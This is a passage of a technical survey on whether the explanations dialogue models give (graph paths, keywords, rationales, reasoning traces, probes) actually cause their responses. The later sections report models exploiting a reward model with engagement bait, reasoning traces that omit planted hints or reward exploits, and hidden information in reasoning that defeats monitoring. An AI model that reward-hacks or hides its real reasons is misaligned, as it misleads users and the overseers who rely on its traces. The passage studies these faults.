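A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, for example from a book to its author. In *OpenDialKG*, Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) collected about 15,000 conversations in which crowdworkers chose facts from such a graph and worked them into their messages. The graph had about 100,000 entities and 1.2 million facts.

Their model starts from an entity in the current turn and walks along the links to an entity that the next turn could mention. In one conversation, a speaker praises the book *Vanishing Girls*. The model follows "written by" to the author and then "wrote" to another of her books, *Annabel*. At each step it scores a neighbouring entity with vector $e$, reached by a relation with vector $r$, as

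$$h_t \cdot e + \Big(\sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\, r_k\Big) \cdot r$$

where $h_t$ is the state of the walk and the $\alpha_{t,k}$ are attention weights over all relations $r_k$. The first term scores the entity and the second scores the relation.

The model's first guess was the entity that the person mentioned next in 13.2% of cases, compared with 3.2% for the best competing model. Its lead was much smaller with 25 guesses (62.2% against 60.2%). When raters picked the most natural continuation, they chose one of this model's paths in 38.6% of cases and one of the next best model's in 31.5%.

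The path is part of the model's computation, since the model can only name an entity that it has reached. But the human speaker in the example mentioned a different book by the same author, *Requiem*, which lies at the end of the same kind of path. The second term of the score is identical for both books, so their scores differ only in the first term, a product of two unreadable vectors. The path therefore explains why the model named a book by this author, but not why it named *Annabel* rather than *Requiem*.

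Moon and colleagues also did not study sentence generation, so the path explains an entity and not a full response. They did not report testing the effect of changing a path. *Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Explainable Reasoning over Augmented Graphs* (2019) generates a response from the selected knowledge and presents this two-stage design as what makes the system explainable. *Towards Large-Scale Interpretable Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Dialogue Systems* (2022) prints paths next to responses. One path leads from the footballer Toni Kroos to the German national team, and the response is that he plays for that team. The match is encouraging, but a generator might well produce such a well-known fact without the path. Giving it a path to a different team would help show whether the response depends on the path.

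### Keywords predicted on the side

Dey and Desarkar (2025), in *BoK*, trained two transformers of about 770 million parameters each, T5 and DialoGPT, to predict the keywords of the next response as well as the response itself. A program extracts the keywords $K$ from the human reply. A small extra layer predicts them from $\phi$, the final-layer vector at the marker where the response begins. The training loss adds the two tasks together:

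$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} - \lambda \sum_{w \in K} \log p(w \mid \phi)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the keywords.

Measured quality did not fall overall. On DailyDialog, DialoGPT's BLEU-4 rose from 11.68 to 14.92. Human judges also compared the keyword version with one trained on all the words of the reply. They preferred the keyword version in 46% of cases and the other in 34%, though they saw only 50 conversations from DailyDialog.

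The predicted keywords often suit the response. When someone asks what some roses cost, the keywords include "dozen", "price" and "dollars", and the response begins "$20 per dozen". But when a florist suggests red roses, the keywords include "sounds" and "good", and the response is "no, i don't like red roses at all."

Such mismatches are possible because the decoder never receives the keywords. This is the second design, so Dey and Desarkar call it "post-hoc interpretability". The swap test would be pointless here, because changing "dozen" to "each" in the list cannot affect the response. Training on keywords changed the model and probably made its responses more specific, but that doesn't mean the keywords shown for a given turn caused the response.

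The keywords come from the final-layer vector at the start marker, which in a standard transformer directly determines only the first token of the response. Later tokens draw on the vectors at that position in lower layers, so the shared vector doesn't establish that the keywords cause the response. A fair test would shift those lower-layer vectors until, say, "gym" became a likely keyword, then check whether the response turned to exercise. Dey and Desarkar did not report such a test.

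### Choosing a decoder for every word

In a booking or search system, another component often selects the content of a reply, and the generator only puts it into words. The generator's input is a record such as "name: The Golden Curry; food: Japanese; customer rating: 1 out of 5". *Interpretable NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Heterogeneous Rendering Machines* (Li and Yao, 2020) describes a generator with three decoders. One copies a value from the record, one rewords a value (turning "1 out of 5" into "low customer ratings"), and one supplies general words such as "is". A switch selects one of the three decoders at each step.

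A hard switch uses exactly one decoder, so the choice helps cause the next word. A soft switch mixes the predictions of all three. Li and Yao compared two kinds of hard switch with a soft one. For the human evaluation, 15 people judged whether the model had linked each value in the record to the right words:

| Switch | BLEU, restaurant descriptions (E2E-NLG) | BLEU, laptops | Values linked correctly |
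|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, nearest vector | 0.681 | 0.554 | 87.2% |
| Hard, sampled from probabilities | 0.667 | 0.561 | 81.5% |
| Soft | 0.697 | 0.591 | 62.1% |

Among these systems, this is the clearest measurement of how much a readable choice lowers performance, since only the switch differs. The hard switches lowered BLEU by 0.016 to 0.037 points on these two datasets and made the links much easier to follow. However, the judges rated whether the links looked plausible, and Li and Yao did not force the switch to a different decoder to see how the wording would change.

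The decoders' names can also be misleading. The third decoder is supposed to produce words that don't depend on the record. But it starts from the hidden state of the previous step, and if the rewording decoder produced that state, the state already contains information from the record. A word labelled as general may therefore depend on the restaurant's rating. Li and Yao also rely on attention weights to show which value the rewording decoder used, though there are doubts about whether such weights explain a model's output.

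### What a readable label leaves open

In the other systems where the choice does influence the response, it also explains only part of that response. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, "How much is it?" and "May I try this one on?" are both questions on the current subject, so the act can explain why the customer asked a question but not why the question was about the price. The decoder determines the rest, and it is as hard to interpret as any other. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user asks where a friend lives. A single code, named "give loc info", led to both "Tom is at 753 University Ave, and a road block" and "Comfort Inn is at 7 miles away."

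A rough calculation shows how much of a response the label leaves unexplained. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Knowing which of seven acts a response has can remove at most 2.8 bits of uncertainty on average, and knowing which of 125 codes it has can remove at most 7. At the perplexity of Sankar and colleagues' transformer on DailyDialog, a human reply contains about 4.8 bits per token, or about 48 bits for ten tokens. These figures come from different models and data, but most of the wording must come from something other than the label. More labels would narrow the gap, but people would have a longer list to learn.

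A clear name also doesn't show that an intermediate choice influences the response. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined 65,536 learned features of an image model. About 20% were easy to interpret but had little effect on the output, and about 19% were both easy to interpret and influential. Nobody has published a comparable count for dialogue models, and these features were found after training, so the proportions may differ for choices that designers build in.

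Recent language models with built-in concepts make the swap test easier to run. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), a layer of named neurons feeds the final step that predicts the next token. The test is to set the "sport" neuron to a high value and see whether the text turns to sport. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does something similar with directions that the model learns during training and uses for its predictions. The same change in strength can have very different effects for different concepts, so the method adjusts the strength until the largest effect on any token reaches a fixed target.

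Steering of this kind shows that amplifying a concept strongly enough can change the output. Explaining a particular response requires the opposite experiment. If an assistant brings up football while its "sport" neuron is active, we would switch the neuron off and regenerate the response to the same conversation. If the assistant still talks about football, the neuron was not necessary for that response, even if amplifying it reliably makes the assistant talk about sport.

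## Written reasons for a response

A sentence can give a reason for a response, including facts that nobody in the conversation mentioned, which a dialogue act or a keyword can't do. If someone says they have just painted the kitchen and a model replies "Pizza tonight, then?", a sentence can explain the reply by stating that tired people don't want to cook.

### Common sense as a hidden variable

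Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation*, treated that connecting idea as a hidden variable. A response $R$ depends on the history $H$ and on common sense $CS$, which speakers rarely state because their listeners already have it. The researchers wrote this as $P(R \mid H, CS)$ and replaced $CS$ with a written explanation $E$, so that they could change the explanation and observe the effect.

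The researchers first asked people to write the explanations, but the quality varied too much, so they used a language model with 770 million parameters, trained on people's explanations of events in short stories. They took 1,200 conversations, 300 each from DailyDialog and three other datasets, and treated the last turn of each as the response. The model generated five explanations for each response, one for each kind of cause (an event, an emotion, a location, a possession or some other attribute), for a total of 6,000.

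Three annotators then judged whether each of the 6,000 machine-written explanations was relevant to the response, did more than repeat an earlier turn, and was plausible. Plausibility had the lowest pass rate, at 37%. Only 1,560 explanations (26%) passed all three criteria with all three annotators, and the tests use these.

### Telling a good reason from a bad one

In one of the conversations, Casey learns that there is a buyer for the house. Casey replies, "Oh Boy! I'm so happy", and adds that hiring an estate agent was a good idea. An approved explanation is "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy". The researchers damaged it in six ways. Three kept it readable but broke the logic:

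- **Swapped:** "I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house"
- **Invalid:** "I am in a house causes I am so happy"
- **Negated:** "I found a buyer for the house does not cause I am so happy"

The other three turned it into gibberish by shuffling the words, reversing them or dropping 30% of them.

The inference test checks whether the response is more probable after the valid explanation $E$ than after a damaged one $E'$:

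$$P(R \mid E, H) > P(R \mid E', H)$$

The attribution test reverses the roles. It adds "why" after the response, as if someone had asked, and checks whether the valid explanation is the more probable answer:

$$P(E \mid H, R) > P(E' \mid H, R)$$

Both tests use the average negative log-probability per token. If Casey's reply scores 2.40 after the valid explanation and 2.38 after the nonsensical swapped one (invented figures), the model fails the item because it gave the reply a slightly higher probability after the swapped explanation. A model that guessed at random would pass about half the items.

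The models had between 139 and 406 million parameters where Zhou and colleagues give a size. The ranges below, in per cent of items passed, cover the four datasets:

| Model | Inference, broken logic | Inference, gibberish | Attribution, broken logic | Attribution, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 57–64 | 71–87 | 46–49 | 91–93 |
| GPT-2 trained on knowledge-based chat | 49–50 | 76–81 | 55–57 | 96–97 |
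| BlenderBot | 46–55 | 41–49 | 58–60 | 83–87 |
| BART-base | 53–60 | 36–43 | 39–44 | 50–52 |
| BART-large | 48–52 | 49–57 | 40–42 | 88–94 |
| People (on a 5% sample) | 90–100 | 100 | 90–100 | 100 |

Every model scored close to chance at distinguishing valid reasons from ones with broken logic. The margins were also small. DialoGPT's largest average difference in the inference test was 0.03, which makes each token of the response about 3% more probable. Most models could distinguish gibberish from a valid reason when scoring it as an answer, but BlenderBot and BART-base often assigned a response a higher probability after gibberish than after a valid reason. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models do not understand the causal relation between an explanation and a response.

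The inference test is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears from the numbers. Casey's history already contains the news about the buyer, so the model doesn't need the explanation. All three readable corruptions also contain "I am so happy", and that repetition alone makes "I'm so happy" more probable. Even a model that understood the situation perfectly might therefore show only a small difference.

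In the attribution test, some models consistently preferred the wrong answer rather than guessing. DialoGPT chose the valid explanation over the negated one only 31% of the time, and BART-large only 19%. The per-token average may contribute to this, because "does not cause" is two words longer than "causes", and the extra words lower the average if they are easy to predict.

Zhou and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Fine-tuning BART-base on half of the approved explanations left its accuracy at rejecting broken logic at around 60%, so unfamiliarity with the format was not the main problem. BART-large, three times the size of BART-base, was much better at rejecting gibberish in the attribution test (91% versus 51%) but no better at rejecting broken logic. However, a threefold increase in size among models this small does not show how today's chat assistants would perform.

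More importantly for explanation, the responses came from people. A model that passed would have recognised why Casey was happy, but it could still produce its own replies without using any such reason.

### Writing the reason first

A model can also be trained to write the reason first and then respond on the basis of it. Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) trained DialoGPT to do this in *Think Before You Speak*. The reasons in the training data were facts from ConceptNet, a database in which each fact links two concepts. A program searched for facts with one concept in a turn and the other in the next turn. If a customer wants flowers and the florist suggests red roses, the matching fact is that a rose is a type of flower. The model learned to generate the fact from the dialogue history, and then the response from the history and the fact.

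Judges compared the model's responses with those of an ordinary fine-tuned DialoGPT on 300 test conversations. They found the model's responses more informative, specific and sensible, but no more grammatical, coherent or engaging.

Zhou and colleagues describe the generated knowledge as a faithful explanation. Annotators judged that the response used the knowledge in about 77% of cases, but this measures only plausibility. The researchers also intervened by replacing the knowledge with some from a random other conversation and generating the response again. Its quality fell significantly on four of the six criteria, so the text does influence the response. However, irrelevant text might make any response worse, so the fall in quality doesn't show that the response followed the new fact.

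The model's mistakes are better evidence of whether it uses the reasons it writes. In one conversation, a speaker saw something moving in the woods and grabbed a gun. The model wrote that "move" is related to "change" and responded, "Did you change your mind?" Nothing else in the conversation leads to that question, so the model probably did base its response on the written reason, silly as it was. In another case, the model wrote a muddled remark about young men and then a response about anger that didn't use it.

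### Reasons written with the answer in view

Facts that link one word to another cannot explain a response that combines information from several turns. *Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents* (Chae, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who has lost her handbag. She mentions in different turns that she went shopping after lunch, that the bag is not in her car and that her friend's office doesn't have it. A good reply suggests looking where she had lunch. The paper's model, DOCTOR, writes a chain of thought, made up of questions and answers about such clues, and a separate dialogue model receives it along with the dialogue history.

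To create training data, ChatGPT wrote chains for 10,000 conversations. It received the history and also the true response $u_t$, and its task was to write a rationale $Z$ that would lead to that response. Two filters removed about a quarter of the results. The first rejected rationales that did not fit the conversation. The second kept a rationale if a dialogue model with three billion parameters satisfied

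$$\frac{P(u_t \mid Z, U_{<t})}{P(u_t \mid U_{<t})} > 0.95$$

where $U_{<t}$ is the history. This ratio measures an effect on the response, much as LERG does for single words, though for a human reply. The threshold is lenient: a rationale that makes the true response 4% *less* probable still counts as helpful. DOCTOR itself, with 1.3 billion parameters, then learned to write such rationales from the history alone.

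Judges preferred ChatGPT's responses with DOCTOR's rationales to those without them in 67% of comparisons for naturalness and 58% for specificity. Differences in how consistent and engaging the responses were could be due to chance. Judges also preferred responses with DOCTOR's rationales to those with rationales ChatGPT wrote for itself, again by 67% to 33% for naturalness. *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models* (2024) compared models that received the same commonsense inferences and either reasoned about them in writing or did not. Written reasoning made the responses more specific and engaging but hardly more natural. The gain in naturalness with DOCTOR may therefore come more from the information in the rationales than from the act of reasoning.

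Chae and colleagues report a criterion called faithfulness, but crowdworkers judged it by comparing the rationales with commonsense notes from other datasets. The comparison of responses with and without rationales is better evidence about cause. Only the added text differed, so the rationales must have changed some responses. It is still unknown which statement in a rationale mattered for a given response.

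It is still common to write training rationales with the answer in view. *DemMA* (2026) describes a model that simulates a person with dementia. A larger system first produces each utterance and action, and an annotation step then adds reasoning for them, including the emotion and which memories are accessible. The *VoxMind* (2026) spoken dialogue system uses reasoning generated from the user's query and the correct response. The instructions for generating it require strictly causal reasoning that starts from the query, even though the model writing it already has the answer.

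Reasons written for a response that is already known are justifications, like the explanations that crowdworkers wrote for e-SNLI after seeing the label. A model trained on them learns what a good justification looks like. When the model is used, it writes its reasons before the response, so they can influence the response, but training on justifications does not ensure that they do.

### Chat models that think before replying

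Newer chat models learn to reason mostly through rewards. *RLVER* (2025) trains a model to comfort a friend and tells it to think about its strategy before each reply. A reply gets no reward if the thinking is not inside the required markers. This rule requires a reason but places no condition on its content. The paper also trains a version without thinking, so readers can compare the two and see what thinking adds to performance.

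Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, made the same kind of comparison for general chat. They trained models with seven and eight billion parameters on requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For a request $x$, the model $\pi$ generates a reasoning trace $z$ and then a response $y$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(y, x)$$

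Here $r$ is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores the response. The average scores on three chat benchmarks were:

| Starting model | Trained without thinking | Trained with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Thinking helped in every case, though not on every task. The first model got slightly worse at creative writing, for example. Bhaskar and colleagues also report that during training, the best model began using its traces to list the constraints in a request, group ideas by theme and revisit earlier parts of its plan.

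These are descriptions of the text, and the main experiments do not test whether a response follows its trace. Training favours traces that lead to higher-scoring responses, which is a reason to expect some influence, but the reward depends only on $y$ and $x$, not on whether the trace is an accurate account. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does not reveal its reasoning, so the researchers created the models' first examples of thinking by having it write a simulated trace before each response.

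In a side experiment, the thinking models learned to exploit the reward model with subtle tricks such as engagement bait (phrases meant to keep the user talking). If a reply ends with bait, part of the reason is that bait earned high reward in training. A trace that included only the wish to be helpful would omit that reason.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a trace omits causes by adding one themselves. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, it was a cause, and a faithful trace should mention it.

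*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested twelve reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. It used six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by someone else (which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree), metadata, and information the model should not have used. The total of 41,832 runs matches one run without a hint and six with hints for each model and question. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with hints.

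| Models or hints | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 study) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 study) | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, lowest of the twelve | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, highest of the twelve | 89.9% |
| Hints that appeal to consistency, all twelve | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy hints, all twelve | 53.9% |

The kind of training predicted these rates better than model size did. The 2025 study that Young cites, by Claude's developer Anthropic, found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a thorough-looking trace is not evidence of honesty.

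The percentages depend on the method used to identify acknowledgements. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, their agreement after correcting for chance was as low as 0.06, which is almost none. This is a problem for dialogue because users often suggest answers to chat assistants.

A simple keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the visible answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and omit most of what is in the trace. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

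### Cutting and editing the reasoning

A hint test checks whether a reasoning trace omits something that influenced the answer. Cutting or editing the trace tests whether the reasons it does contain affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies the distinction between direct and indirect effects to these traces. The prompt can influence the answer indirectly, through the reasoning, or directly, in which case the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

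Suppose an assistant's trace concludes that the traveller who lands at six will be in the city by seven. We change "seven" to "nine" and let the assistant continue. If it now suggests dinner at half past nine, it used the trace. If it still suggests half past seven, it probably worked out the time from the prompt, but it might instead have noticed our error and corrected it, which would produce the same suggestion.

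In truncation tests, researchers stop the trace early and ask the model for its answer. If the answer is the same after the first sentence, the rest was unnecessary. Researchers first applied these tests to Claude models in 2023 and, according to Young, found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence from such tests that larger models may be less faithful. It also cites a 2026 finding that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

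A sentence can affect an answer in a way that has little to do with its meaning, so influence alone does not make it a faithful explanation. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore defines unfaithfulness as the share of an answer's dependence on earlier steps that the meaning of those steps does not explain. On this definition, the step "she must be hungry" would not faithfully explain the answer "half past seven" if its only effect was to make the model more likely to write a number.

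### Reasoning that the model needs

Hint tests may make reasoning look less faithful than it is. Copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning, so these tests mostly cover cases where the model doesn't need its trace. Two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If a problem has too many steps to solve at once, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which lets other readers see them too.

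According to Young, researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it is not a perfect record of the computation. A monitor may need only some sign of misbehaviour, not a complete explanation. Anthropic's study was less reassuring, because models that had learned to exploit flaws in the reward during training mentioned this in under 2% of cases. Young also cites work showing that models can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary to a human reader.

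The argument from necessity also has a gap, because people may misinterpret reasoning even when the model uses it. One of the papers cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* suggests treating a trace as an external store for the model's computation rather than as a message to a reader.

Many chat replies need no such store. A small model from 2019 could produce "Pizza tonight, then?" in one pass. Other replies take more work. The dinner suggestion requires a little arithmetic, and a request for an essay outline may have a dozen constraints to keep track of. Even on the chat benchmarks that Bhaskar and colleagues used, models trained without thinking were often good enough to win comparisons. By the argument from necessity, we should trust the reasoning before a casual reply least. Users also dislike waiting, which creates pressure to shorten this reasoning or move it elsewhere. *Don't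 Wait to Reply* (2026) proposes "proactive" thinking to replace thinking that begins only in reaction to the user.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models for self-consistency, describes a test that is more useful for such replies than a planted hint. The test changes the factor in the prompt that the trace presents as decisive. Suppose the trace before the pizza reply refers to the friend's aching arms. We replace "My arms are killing me" with "I could do another room" and generate several new replies. If the model suggests pizza just as often, the aching arms were not decisive, however sensible that explanation sounded. The paint in the kitchen might still have been decisive, but we would need a second test to find out.

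## Probing what a dialogue model represents

A reason that a model writes is one more piece of its output, and it may omit what actually produced the response. Probes bypass the model's wording and test whether its internal vectors contain some property of the conversation, such as the topic. (Zhou and colleagues' study of commonsense explanations also has "probing" in its title, but it compared output probabilities, not internal vectors.)

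### Eight tests for frozen models

In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) applied this method to small generators. They trained a recurrent network, a recurrent network with attention and a transformer on DailyDialog, each in two sizes. They trained the smaller versions, with about 14 million parameters, from scratch and first pretrained the larger ones, with about 70 million, on Wikipedia articles.

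The researchers then froze each model and ran it on texts from eight other tasks. They trained a separate two-layer network to predict each task's labels from the model's vectors. The idea is that if a model is good at answering questions, its vectors should show what a question asks for.

They compared three kinds of vector:

- **Word embeddings:** one average of the embeddings for the current turn and one for all earlier turns.
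- **Encoder state:** the output of the encoder, which the decoder uses to generate the response.
- **Combined:** the two joined end to end.

As a baseline, they averaged GloVe vectors in the same way as the word embeddings. GloVe is a widely used set of word vectors based on how often words occur together, so it involves no training on dialogue. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the range of the three large models' combined vectors in the last column:

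| What the probe predicts | Most common label | GloVe | Large dialogue models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of answer a question asks for | 18.8 | 86.5 | 85.6–90.0 |
| Whether one turn entails or contradicts another | 34.5 | 70.3 | 69.4–70.2 |
| Dialogue act and domain, such as giving hotel details | 17.0 | 91.6 | 91.1–92.0 |
| Intent over several turns, such as finding a restaurant | 6.5 | 70.5 | 70.5–75.9 |
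| Intent of a single request | 14.3 | 97.8 | 97.6–98.1 |
| Whether a sentence resolves a pronoun correctly | 56.3 | 49.9 | 48.8–50.4 |
| Sentiment of a turn | 37.8 | 75.1 | 69.1–73.5 |
| Topic of a DailyDialog conversation | 34.7 | 54.3 | 61.4–62.9 |

On average, GloVe scored 74.5%, and the three large models scored 74.7%, 75.7% and 75.9%. Training on dialogue therefore added very little information that this classifier could detect. Saleh and colleagues concluded that the small models struggle with basic conversational skills and that the large ones have not mastered them either.

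Some of the eight tasks are more informative than others. On the pronoun task, every set of vectors did worse than always guessing the most common label, so the task adds mostly noise to the average. On single requests, GloVe scored 97.8%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The large models were clearly better than GloVe at predicting the topic, the only task that used text from DailyDialog. The researchers think the results elsewhere may be weak partly because the models generalise poorly to other kinds of text.

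The encoder states often did worse than the model's own word embeddings. In the small transformer, they averaged 60.7%, compared with 74.7% for the embeddings, and in the small recurrent network, 64.4% compared with 70.5%. (The recurrent averages are recomputed from the eight scores because the printed averages don't match them.) The encoder may discard information that doesn't help it predict the next turn. In DailyDialog, for example, people sometimes answer a question with another question, so the type of answer requested is a less reliable guide to the reply.

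For the transformers, another possible explanation is that averaging removed information that the decoder had. The researchers averaged the encoder's output over whole turns, but a transformer's decoder can attend to each position separately.

### Training on shuffled conversations

Sankar and colleagues had damaged the history only at test time. Saleh and colleagues shuffled the turns of the training conversations instead, trained new models on them, and probed the encoder states. Each cell shows the result with ordered training data, then with shuffled data:

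| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent | 27.2 → 29.0 | 64.4 → 63.6 | 62.5 → 57.0 | 56.8 → 56.8 |
| Small recurrent with attention | 26.0 → 28.8 | 67.8 → 67.9 | 64.7 → 57.9 | 59.0 → 59.3 |
| Small transformer | 29.3 → 30.8 | 60.7 → 58.9 | 57.4 → 53.5 | 55.4 → 63.8 |
| Large recurrent | 17.0 → 19.1 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 67.8 → 64.7 | 61.0 → 65.4 |
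| Large recurrent with attention | 16.5 → 19.6 | 74.0 → 73.4 | 70.4 → 64.7 | 63.0 → 65.4 |
| Large transformer | 19.8 → 21.4 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 58.8 → 56.3 | 64.1 → 64.2 |

Average accuracy fell by less than two points. The researchers concluded that the models learn essentially the same things from shuffled conversations as from ordered ones, and so make little use of turn-taking.

The results for individual tasks suggest a narrower conclusion, since accuracy on sentiment fell in all six models, by 2.5 to 6.8 points, while accuracy on topic never fell. This makes sense because a conversation has the same topic in any order, but how a speaker feels may depend on what has just happened. However, one consistent pattern among eight tasks could be luck, and the paper gives only one figure per model.

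The rise in perplexity is also larger than it looks, though the researchers call it minor. In the large recurrent network with attention, it makes a ten-token human reply less than a fifth as probable. That model had learned something useful from the order of turns, even though the average probing score hardly shows it.

### From "a probe can read it" to "the model uses it"

To explain the response "How much is it?" using information that a probe found in the history vector, we have to show that the vector really contained that information and that the model used it.

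The first step can fail because a probe is itself a trained network. If it has enough capacity, it can learn the task from the words alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a task such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Coat" might always count as a verb and "buy" always as a preposition. The model being probed cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined

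$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, a pre-trained recurrent language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the vector's components, scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The control task scores show that the first probe can memorise much more, although the two are almost equally accurate on the real task. Reducing the first probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

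Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested it was the most selective of the probes. The paper questions the assumption that random labels prevent the model's vectors from helping, since a probe can memorise a label for each word more easily when the vectors make the words easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang suspected the same effect when they compared two layers of ELMo. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate but less selective, possibly because word identity is easier to read there.

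Saleh and colleagues used a two-layer probe and reported no control tasks, so memorisation by the probe may have raised their scores. This matters less for their main claim, which is that the scores are low. It matters more for treating the 92% on dialogue acts as a sign of understanding. That score is weak evidence in any case, because averaged GloVe word vectors, which contain no analysis of the conversation, scored 91.6% on the same task.

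Giving single words random labels doesn't work as a control when the real labels belong to a whole turn or conversation, but researchers can adapt the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal vector from a written chain of reasoning into another run (patching) will help. Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than this control. Dialogue probes would need a similar control for turn number, because greetings come early and thanks come late.

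*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a test of whether a model encodes a property. But even a perfectly selective probe would show only that the model encodes the property, not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that require a property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that don't. Probes read the property about equally well from both. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's vectors and measured how much its predictions suffered. A probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

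In the simplest case, where a linear probe reads a property along a single direction $w$ of length one, removing it from a vector $h$ means subtracting the part that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

In the shop example, we could remove the direction that separates statements from questions, so that the probe gets the same value, zero, for every text, and then generate the response again. If the model is still as likely to generate the question about the price, the question didn't depend on that direction. The model may still have used a copy of the information elsewhere in the vector, so researchers need to check that a new probe can't find it.

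Saleh and colleagues acknowledged that a model might have good vectors but a decoder that cannot use them. They argue that a model must encode information before it can use it, so a model that cannot identify a user's sentiment is unlikely to use it when generating a response. They also found that models with lower perplexity tended to have better probing scores, with a correlation of about −0.75 within each size group. This is weak support because each group had only six models, and they say it does not establish a causal link.

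The reply makes low scores more informative than high ones, because information that is absent cannot explain the response. But a low score shows absence only if the probe would have found the information had it been there, and averaging over turns or using unfamiliar text can hide it. Sentiment information seems largely present. The ordered models' encoder states scored between 57.4% and 70.4%, well above the 37.8% for guessing the most common label. Whether the models used the information remains open, and finding out requires an intervention.

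### The user a chat model assumes

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such an intervention into a chat window. Their system, TalkTuner, shows what the vectors of the chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B indicate about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change these values.

To train the probes, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations with users who had specified attributes, such as gender. After each conversation, they appended a sentence beginning "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained linear probes on the vector at its last token. The best of these "reading" probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training.

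The appended sentence prompts the model to guess, so the guess might exist only because the researchers asked for it. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's own message. These "control" probes, which are unrelated to control tasks, were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%.

For the causal test, the researchers shifted the vectors in ten layers along a probe's direction while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. For each question, they generated two answers with opposite settings, such as high and low status. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its setting, which it could do half the time by guessing.

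| Direction taken from | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

The probes that were slightly worse at reading an attribute were better at changing the model's responses. The researchers suggest this is because these probes were trained on vectors from points where the model is about to handle many kinds of requests, rather than from one artificial guessing task. Whatever the reason, the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the one that identifies what the model uses.

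Some effects were surprising. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. In the user study, a participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after setting the status to low.

The study had 19 participants, mostly students and researchers. After six turns, the dashboard identified their age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). A reading that is wrong about the user can still correctly explain the model's responses. For example, one man got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female.

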